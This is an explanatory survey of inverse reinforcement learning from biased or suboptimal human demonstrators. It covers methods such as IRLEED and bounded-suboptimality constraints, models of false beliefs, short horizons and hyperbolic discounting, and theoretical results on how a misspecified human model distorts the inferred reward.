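Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, doesn't need a ranking. It gives each demonstrator i a rationality parameter βᵢ and a deviation εᵢ from the shared weights θ, so that the person acts on the weights θ + εᵢ. It fits θ and every βᵢ and εᵢ together by maximum likelihood. Each person's demonstrations move the shared weights towards matching that person's feature totals, with a strength proportional to βᵢ, so someone with a β of 5 counts five times as much as someone with a β of 1.

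On simulated grids with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30 per cent better on average than ordinary IRL's. In a simulated moon landing with noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 128 per cent of the best demonstrator's score, compared with 68 per cent for a pooled method. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined a program's Atari play with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders, compared with 755 for the pooled method, and 9,336 in Q\*bert, compared with 8,182. But the human recordings differed from the program's in colour and frame rate, and every method did badly using them alone, so the Atari comparison tests tolerance of mismatched recordings at least as much as tolerance of human error.

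IRLEED needs demonstrations grouped by person, but no information about how good each person is. It isn't guaranteed to find the true reward, because any set of weights v can be added to θ and subtracted from every εᵢ without changing the fit. The practical version chooses among these equally good fits by penalising large deviations, which amounts to assuming that people's errors differ and roughly cancel out. If every driver in the data overrates the river road, IRLEED will include that bias in the shared reward.

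### Limits on how badly people do

Another approach drops the model of noise and keeps every reward that is consistent with the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts from one optimal expert and adds suboptimal ones, each with a known limit on how much worse they do. The paper's example is a racing team with data from professionals, test drivers and beginners.

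Suppose each road's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the optimal driver takes the river road. This shows only that the river road is at least as good as the town road, which is true of half of all possible pairs of rewards. If a second driver takes the town road, and the learner knows that this driver does at most 0.1 points worse than the first, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.1. Fewer than 10 per cent of all possible pairs meet both conditions.

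Poiani and colleagues prove that this works in general. A second, imperfect expert limits how bad an action can be, but only if they take the action and the optimal expert does not. The most useful imperfect expert therefore behaves very differently from the optimal one and does almost as well. If the imperfect expert takes the action only one time in ten, that limit may be ten times looser, and the learner also needs more data to estimate how often they take it. Extra experts do not resolve the ambiguity described earlier, where a bonus for a full tank cancels out over time.

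*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the learner know which expert is optimal. Instead, someone declares a limit εₖ on how far each person k falls short of the best possible total reward. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every person stays within their limit, so adding a person can never enlarge this set.

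Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the surviving rewards are nearly right, meaning that truly optimal behaviour is close to optimal under all of them. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has small limits. The second is that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. That demonstrator's declared limit must be close to their actual shortfall, but no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal.

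The test of the second case used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and walked past the rest. The test measured how far optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a noisily rational learner, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That learner assigns high reward to what people do often, and most demonstrators walked past any given shortcut.

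A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and got the others wrong. The learned reward ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the noisily rational learner. In the grid test, that learner used a β of 1 for everyone and did not allow for personal deviations, so its result there is weak evidence of how IRLEED would have done. The demonstrators' errors in both tests also came from fixed gaps in knowledge, which are a different problem from random noise.

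Setting the limits is difficult because limits that are too loose rule out few rewards, while limits that are too tight rule out the true one. The observed behaviour cannot show that a limit is too tight, because a constant reward satisfies any limit, even zero. To avoid choosing a constant reward, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. When nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on separate data, which requires some other way to recognise good performance.

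## What if the person errs in a systematic way?

Suppose again that the river road is worth one point more than the town road and that β is 1, but the driver wrongly believes that the river road is slow and marks it down by two points every morning. The driver then acts as if it were worth one point less than the town road, and takes it on only 27 mornings in 100. A learner that models only random errors takes the logarithm of 27/73 and infers a gap of −1. The estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 points after 100 mornings and about 0.02 after 10,000, but it still converges on −1 rather than the true gap of 1. The learner can allow for random slips because the noisily rational formula predicts their proportions, but more data doesn't correct for the markdown, because it pushes every choice in the same direction.

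*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict very accurately when this person will next smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans explain that a learner can be wrong about which actions a person can take, what information they have, or what their long-term plans are. All three belong to the behavioural model, so a mistake about any of them is optimisation error.

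### Options the person did not have

A learner that wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may infer that they preferred not to take it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. The noisily rational formula divides by a sum over all the options. If the learner includes the cheap packet in that sum, it treats the purchase as a decision against that packet and infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

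Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids containing lava. Each simulated person picked the best path from their own choice set, and the learner interpreted that choice using a different set. They measured how much true reward the learner lost compared with one that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the learner's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its best path. The average loss was also close to zero when both sets contained the best path. When only the learner's set contained it, the average loss was 0.23 if that set also included everything the person could have chosen, and 2.06 if it left out some of the person's options. A few very large losses, the worst of them 24.7, account for the 2.06 average.

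The disasters happen when the learner's set of options omits those that were worse than the person's choice. Suppose the person can choose only between two long paths through lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the learner's set leaves out the other bad path, and the alternatives it does include are all shorter with less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst path available. The learner then concludes that they want long walks and lava, the opposite of the truth. This cannot happen if the person had at least two options and the learner's set includes them all, because at least one is then worse than the one they took.

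Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set. That would not have helped in the shopper's case, where the learner misinterpreted the purchase because its choice set was already too large. In another of their tests, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner also considered one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This extra path led to a loss of 0.67.

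### What the person believes

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the walker knew this will look for another motive, such as a fondness for walking. More generally, a person plans with their own beliefs about what each action leads to, which may differ from the real probabilities:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

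Here p̂ is what the person believes. If a driver wrongly thinks that the river road floods whenever it rains, and the learner plans with the true probabilities p, the learner will infer that the driver dislikes the river in wet weather. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied how to infer such beliefs from behaviour.

A learner that allows for false beliefs has more ways to explain a person's behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or may have known and gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the short route. Evans and colleagues built a learner that assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and it treats both explanations as possible.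 They also asked 40 people to explain the same walk, without telling them what the walker knew. The participants gave false beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation.

### How far ahead the person looks

The simplest way to model a short-sighted person is to stop the planning equation after a fixed number of steps, h:

Qₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), with Q₀ = 0

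A driver with h = 1 considers only this morning's reward. They take the river road even when it will leave them without petrol tomorrow, and a learner that assumes full planning infers that they don't mind being stranded.

Other people look far ahead but change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the bias. Suppose k is 1 and a walker values the vegetarian café at 10 and the doughnut shop at 6. At the start of the walk, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café five, so they are worth 6/5 = 1.2 and 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and the walker sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut shop is worth 6 and the café, one step away, is worth 10/2 = 5, so the walker goes in. Discounting at a constant rate cannot produce this reversal,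 because it keeps the ratio between the two values the same at every distance.

A "naive" walker expects to keep to the plan, so takes the short route and gives in, while a "sophisticated" walker predicts the lapse and takes the long way round. Evans and colleagues gave their learner three episodes, two in which someone ate at the doughnut shop and one in which the same person took the long route to the café. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A learner that didn't model hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

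The evidence that the first learner is right comes from human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so it is uncertain whether most people would agree. In a separate test, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café, and who knew that the walker was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. These results show that the model resembles everyday reasoning about other people, but not whether that reasoning finds people's real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a different standard.

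Steinhardt and Evans show how the same bias misleads a learner over time. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that requires one point of effort, and she leaves it until the last day. A perfect planner would do the task at once or never. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes optimal choice plus noise is very confident that the finished task is worth less to her than the effort. When she then does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its initial beliefs. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing the task.

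Plans can also mislead a learner when the person carries them out without error. Someone may do 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. A model in which the person values the goal, but which is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, could easily score lower, so choosing the model that best fits the record would favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans add that the available data make this problem worse, because online services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and the long histories they hold leave out what people do offline.

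### Limited computation

A fixed horizon does not account for some problems being harder than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach in a maze. In a second maze, the orange star is harder to find, although the best path to it is not longer, and the person goes to the blue star instead. The noisily rational formula cannot explain the switch because it depends only on the true values of the actions, which are the same in both mazes.

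Jacob and colleagues give each decision a budget b, the number of planning steps the person takes before acting:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

The sum is over possible budgets, and the learner fits the reward and the distribution p(b) together. This is computationally feasible when the planning method improves its answer step by step, because a single run of 20 steps also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

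They first tried this on simulated agents with budgets from 1 to 20 in a maze with five exits. The method predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 per cent for a noisily rational model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. But these agents planned in exactly the way the learner assumed. With real people, the gains nearly vanished. In a game where one player describes a colour to another, the two kinds of model were within a percentage point. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 per cent for a model that varied a different search setting.

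The inferred budgets were sensible, rising with the strength of the chess player, the strength of the opponent and the time allowed per move. But in both games the players' goals are already known, so the results support budgets as a description of how people think but don't show how much budgets help recover an unknown reward.

### When a bias misleads and when it helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much it matters to model the bias correctly. They simulated the people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked the learner's answers against it. They altered the equation for optimal planning one part at a time.

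| Bias | How the simulated person plans |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Replaces the maximum over actions with an average that favours better actions |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales; a high n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Inflates the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Distorted gains and losses | Shrinks large rewards, and weighs losses by a separate factor |
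| Attention to peaks | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Short horizon | Stops planning after h steps |
| Heavy discounting | Uses too low a γ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and gently later |

The main tests used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner calculated the probability of every reward exactly, so computation error did not affect the results. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and a learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 rewards scores about 4.2.

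The learner scored far worse when it assumed every simulated person was noisily rational with β = 10 than when it knew the person's bias. This gap was much larger than any difference between correctly modelled biases, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs.

Inferring a short-sighted agent's reward can leave the learner worse off than inferring nothing. On a small icy grid with holes, one reward lies near the agent and another further off. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead cannot see the distant reward, so it walks to the near one. A learner that assumes the agent is noisily rational will infer that the near reward is worth about as much as the distant one, or more. If the distant reward is really worth far more, the learner's belief moves away from the truth, and each further step the agent takes increases the error.

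Part of this damage presumably comes from misplaced confidence, as when a learner overestimates β for a person who is merely noisy.

A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid the worst inference errors. Learners given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those that treated the person's errors as random noise. So did learners that modelled a short planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse.

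Chan and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality. Suppose the short-sighted agent now has a horizon of five steps, the distant reward is worth 4, and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner walks around the hole to the distant reward in both cases, so a learner can't infer the near reward's value from its path. The short-sighted agent goes to the near reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so a learner that knows the horizon can infer the value from the path.

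Behaviour gives information about a reward only if it changes when the reward changes, and a perfect planner often behaves the same way under many different rewards. Chan and colleagues also prove that a noisy chooser's behaviour can reveal the size of a reward where a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals nothing, for the same reason that the noisy driver's mistakes showed the gap between the two roads.

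In the random problems, when the learner saw 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases at some strength made inference easier than perfect planning did. The exception was the distortion of gains and losses. This comparison uses each bias at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths made inference harder. It therefore shows that a bias can help, but it is little evidence about whether a typical person's biases do.

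A driving simulation gave the same pattern. A car had to merge into a lane between two others, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way whatever the weight, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 for an even guess among the four. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about the score for narrowing four candidates down to two. A second method, which returns a single best estimate, also recovered the weights better from short-sighted drivers. That result is weaker because Chan and colleagues started the method's search from the true weights.

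The researchers even suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly. But the learner in these tests knew exactly how far ahead the demonstrator planned, and the researchers acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. A rough model is only enough to do better than treating the person's errors as random noise.

### Mistakes that become habits

All of these models need someone to name the bias in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead model the fact that people repeat themselves. They describe a person who has three routes to work and takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the reward is already known, the noisily rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

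P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. The person draws a policy once and keeps to it, so four days on route A are strong evidence that they will take route A on the fifth.

This changes what a repeated mistake implies about the reward. Suppose that both models give the worse of two roads a 27 per cent chance on the first day, and that the driver never departs from a habit. The probability that the driver takes the worse road four mornings in a row is then 0.27⁴, or about 0.5 per cent, under the noisily rational model and 27 per cent under the policy model. A learner using the first model treats the four mornings as four separate reasons to doubt the true reward, while a learner using the second treats them as one. But repeated good choices also count only once for the second learner, so it has to see the driver in different situations to learn much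 more.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The noisily rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on other people's games in the same kitchens, although it could learn each player's habits only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan supplied the reward in all the tests and left reward inference to future work. They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover an unknown one. The policy model still assumes that most people are close to optimal, so it would handle a severe bias badly.

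### People who are still learning

Some mistakes, unlike habits, fade as the person gains experience. Someone new to a film service tries several genres before learning that they like thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to their taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from watching such a person.

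They first assume only that the person's average shortfall per choice shrinks to zero over time, which is known as having no regret. The program can then find good actions simply by treating the person's latest action as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the program's total shortfall is at most one point more than the person's. The assumption doesn't guarantee that the program will learn anything else. Someone who always picks the first of several options has no regret if that option is worth 1 and the rest nothing, or if all the options are equally good. The person's choices are the same in both cases, so no program can tell the cases apart, and its error about the reward may never shrink.

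The prospects are better if the person is noisily rational about their current estimate of the reward, and that estimate approaches the truth. The program can then count how often the person has taken each action and convert the frequencies into rewards with logarithms, as with the noisy driver. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the program's average error goes to zero if the person learns fast enough, because the early mistakes become a shrinking share of the record. The guarantee requires a known β and is weak for actions that the person rarely takes. In problems with several states, the guarantee covers Q rather than the reward behind it, so the reward remains ambiguous.

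Both results depend on the person eventually getting things right, and a systematic bias can prevent that. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The person has confirmation bias, so the surer they are that an option is good, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. Without the bias, their method of exploring would lead them to the best option. Biechy and colleagues prove that with the bias, for a wide range of starting beliefs, the person has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse option. If that happens, a program that waited for the person to finish learning would record a firm preference for the worse option.

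## How far does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred reward?

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right inferred reward. Chan and colleagues found that a rough model of a bias often avoids the worst errors, but only for particular biases in small simulated problems. Two more general theories differ. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that under reasonable conditions better models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very large error.

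### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. In state s, this is

KL = Σ P*(a | s) · log [P*(a | s) / P̂(a | s)]

where P* is the true probability of each action and P̂ is the probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. If a driver takes the river road on 27 mornings in 100 and the model predicts 73, the divergence is about 0.46.

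Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person stays within the limit in every state, and every recorded action was the most likely one for them, but the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

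In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward a^θ · (1−a)^(1−θ), so high numbers are better if θ is near 1 and low numbers are better if θ is near 0. The learner assumes that the person is noisily rational. This is true unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the person gives a billion times the normal weight to numbers in a tiny interval around one particular value, say 1. If the learner observes only one choice, the number 1, it infers that θ is near 1, when the correct inference is that θ is near 0.

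The divergence stays small because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow. If its width is 10⁻¹⁵, a person with θ near 0 picks a number from it less than once in a million choices. Each number inside the interval is more likely than any number outside it, but a real record of choices would almost never contain a number from the interval. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial, since it places the person's bias on exactly the actions that the learner sees.

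### When better models give better rewards

For their positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. They then prove that

expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL

where θ* is the true parameter list and θ̂ is the inferred one. The average is over the states the person visits, with the model's predictions calculated from the true reward. With an unlimited record, the reasoning takes three steps.

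1. Let the loss at θ be the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the person's actions. No model can have a lower loss than one that gives every action its true probability. At θ*, the learner's loss exceeds this minimum by exactly the average KL divergence.
2. The learner chooses the θ̂ with the lowest loss its model can reach. The loss at θ* is therefore higher than the loss at θ̂ by at most the average KL divergence.
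3. Because of the curvature, the loss at a distance x from its lowest point is at least (c/2)·x² higher. So (c/2)·x² is at most the average KL divergence, which gives the bound.

For the driver who marks the river road down by 2 points, let θ be the gap in reward between the two roads, with β at 1. The learner infers −1 instead of 1, so the squared error is 4. If the learner considers gaps between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the bound is 4.7, which is close to the error. If it considers gaps between −3 and 3, c falls to about 0.045 and the bound rises to 20, which is more than the largest possible error. The curvature is low at the ends of this wider range because a driver who already takes one road almost every morning hardly changes their choices when the gap grows. If the driver marks the river road down by only 0.2 points, the squared error is 0.04 and the two bounds are 0.042 and 0.18.

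Log-concavity means that once raising a reward parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine cells, where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also require the curvature in every state separately. A single choice between two roads that differ in time and scenery fails this requirement, because some changes to the weights on time and scenery leave the gap between the roads unchanged. But the three steps above need only the curvature of the average loss, which a record of varied choices can supply.

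Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular mistakes. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ̂ when the person's is γ*, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with A actions the average KL divergence is at most

2A · |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

The bound is proportional to the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the multiplier is 200. This would allow the true and assumed policies to be almost entirely different, so the theory gives no useful protection against a mistake of 0.01.

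### Grids and a lunar lander

Their experiments gave more encouraging results than these numbers. In three small grids, a simulated person headed for a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated this chance or discounted the future too heavily, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal while assuming the person made neither mistake. The reward error rose with the KL divergence, and small divergences gave only small errors. In one grid, underestimating the chance of an unintended move caused a larger reward error than in the other two, but it also changed the person's behaviour more.

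Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flights. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers built behavioural models that mixed this human policy with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. As the share of the human policy increased, the error in the inferred reward fell, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

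These tests support the theory in easy conditions. In each, the learner had to find one unknown number, and the true reward was among those it could represent. The models in the human test were also improved by mixing in more of the right answer, which someone trying to improve a model of people does not have.

Improving a model of the person without making it fully correct can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose two roads are equally good, but a driver undervalues the river road by one point on wet mornings and overvalues it by one point on dry ones, and half of all mornings are wet. A learner that ignores both biases correctly infers a gap of 0, because they cancel out. If the designer corrects the model for wet mornings only, the average KL divergence between the model and the driver's behaviour halves, from 0.11 to 0.055, but the inferred gap moves from 0 to 0.5. Hong and colleagues'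 theorem shows that the upper limit on the reward error falls as the model improves, which does not establish their claim that the reward itself will steadily improve.

### A distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error as a distance between two lists of numbers. Multiplying a reward by 100 puts it far from the original without changing which policies are better. The rewards 0.01·R and −0.01·R are close together, yet they produce opposite rankings of all policies. They therefore developed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), whose standard version has three steps.

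1. Remove every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. One is the bonus h described earlier, which cancels out over time. Another is a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the action's average reward the same.
2. Divide what remains by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

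The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. Suppose a driver in a single state chooses among three roads with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the average leaves 1, 0 and −1. Rewards of 2, 0 and 1 become 1, −1 and 0. After scaling, the distance is 0.5, although both rewards favour the same road. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 are at distance 0 from the original, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are at distance 1.

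Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the true reward lost, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards. They also prove that some such replacement loses at least another constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the STARC distance is small.

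### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate define robustness for a learner that assumes a rule f turns rewards into policies, when the person really follows a rule g. The learner observes g(R*), the policy that results from the true reward R*, and infers some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) is the same policy. The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if the person did follow f. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, or if they only share the same optimal policies.

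They prove that f is robust to g only if the person always behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own. This lets them list every error each standard model tolerates. The table includes the maximum-causal-entropy model, Ziebart and colleagues' variant with the forward-looking Q.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
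|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | A wrong β | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, which corresponds to 1/β | No simple description |

Wrongly assuming that a person is noisily rational does fairly little harm if the learner only has to find the best action. Suppose a driver takes the best of three roads 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time, however good or bad those two are. The learner will identify the best road but infer that the other two are equally good, so it will give poor advice if the best road closes.

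The definition is strict because it covers every reward the person might have. A driver who undervalues the river road by half a point still takes it more often if it is really worth one point more than the town road, so the learner recommends the right road. But if it is worth only 0.3 points more, the same bias leads the learner to recommend the wrong one. The noisily rational model is therefore not robust to this bias by either standard.

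### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even if the learner only has to find the optimal policies, unless actions never affect what happens next. This is true however small the error is, because the bonus h cancels out at only one discount factor and the behaviour sets no limit on h. If the learner uses the reward with a discount factor 0.01 lower, a bonus of 0.01·h is left over each day. If h is 500 points for a full tank, the driver appears to gain 5 points a day from having a full tank, which could easily outweigh the view.

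Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 for a driver whose actual discount factor is 0.98. It may return any reward that fits the driver's behaviour at 0.99, but these rewards disagree about what is best at 0.98, so they cannot all be right. Using the inferred reward at 0.99 doesn't help, because many rewards could be the driver's true one, and these disagree with one another at 0.99. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the discount factor, rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ by a STARC distance of up to 1, the maximum possible.

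The inferred reward can also be wrong if the learner is mistaken about what actions lead to. Suppose the learner believes the river road floods on one morning in ten, and the reward depends on whether it does. The driver's choices reveal only the road's average reward. At that rate, a driver who gains 10 points from a flood and nothing otherwise averages 1 point, but so does one who loses 80 points in a flood and gains 10 on a dry morning. If the road actually floods on two mornings in ten, the averages are 2 and −8.

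### Why the conclusions differ

Suppose the river road is worth only 0.02 points more than the town road. With β at 1, the driver should take it on 50.5 per cent of mornings. But the driver slightly dislikes the river road's signs, which reduces this to 49.5 per cent. The model leaves out that dislike, so the learner infers a gap of −0.02. Hong and colleagues' squared error is then a negligible 0.0016, while the STARC distance is 1. Any behavioural model that responds smoothly to the reward has this weakness, because a very small reward and its opposite produce almost the same behaviour.

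Both measurements are correct. The driver loses only 0.02 points by following the learner's advice, but that is the most the driver could lose. Whether 0.02 points is small depends on β, and behaviour alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. Hong and colleagues' measure is therefore meaningful only when the scale is known. The STARC distance doesn't need the scale, but it gives a near tie the same weight as a high-stakes choice.

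The theories also treat ambiguity differently. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the record best, and they set ambiguity aside as a separate problem. The effect of this assumption is clearest for a wrong discount factor. Suppose a noisily rational person has discount factor γ* and the learner assumes γ̂. Working back through the equation for Q shows that the inferred reward, when used with the person's own discount factor, is equivalent to

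R*(s, a) + (γ̂ − γ*) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [h(s′) − V*(s′)]

Here V*(s′) is the most the person can expect to gain from state s′ onwards, and h is whatever bonus the learner included. If the reward class fixes h, the error shrinks in proportion to the mistake in the discount factor, as Hong and colleagues' bound suggests, but if h is free, the same small mistake multiplies a number that can be arbitrarily large. The two results are therefore compatible.

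Most learners would not choose a bonus of 500 points for a full tank, because designers usually favour small or simple rewards. Skalse and Abate show that the observed behaviour cannot justify this preference, but they do not show that learners usually go wrong. Hong and colleagues' guarantee is an average over possible records for one true reward, and their experiments did not search for bad cases. Skalse and Abate also criticise them for leaving open whether strong log-concavity is typical. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when this assumption fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically wrong reward. Their optimism is most convincing when a designer has reduced the reward to a few quantities and uses it where the learner observed the person, and much less convincing for a neural-network reward that has to work in new environments.

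### What happens when the reward class is too narrow

Neither theory's main results allow for representation error, because Hong and colleagues assume that the true parameters are in the reward class, and Skalse and Abate let the learner consider every possible reward. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate generalise their definitions to restricted sets of rewards and report that most of their analysis carries over.

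Restricting the rewards that the learner considers may let it tolerate errors it otherwise couldn't, because it leaves fewer rewards to confuse with the true one. But it also reduces the range of behaviour that the learner can account for. For the driver who likes the view, there may be no weights on minutes, fuel and hills that reproduce the driver's choices. The definition of robustness then doesn't apply, because it requires a reward that fits exactly.

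Hong and colleagues' bound still applies if we treat θ* as the driver's true weights on minutes, fuel and hills, and count the effect of the view as part of the error in the behavioural model. The bound then limits how far the view can distort those three weights, provided the curvature condition holds. It can't be used to estimate how much the driver values the view.

Adding features to the reward class can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it, because the constant c is the curvature in the flattest direction and an extra parameter can't raise it. If the class grows until it can express the bonus h, the reward can change in some direction without changing the behaviour, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the bound becomes infinite. This is a second reason, besides the driver's Monday traffic jams, why a wider class gives less protection against a wrong behavioural model.

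### Demonstrations in several environments

Watching the person in environments that work differently can increase the curvature without narrowing the class. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights, and that the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. The learner first observes the expert in each available environment. It then uses its reward estimate to choose the environment that would add the most curvature in the directions where the curvature is lowest.

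Villin and colleagues prove that, in the worst of the available environments, the loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, the rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. A new environment adds a loss from any part of the reward that matters there but that none of the earlier environments revealed. More demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce this added loss. Haug and colleagues describe a similar loss with teaching risk, but there the gap is in the features rather than in the set of environments.

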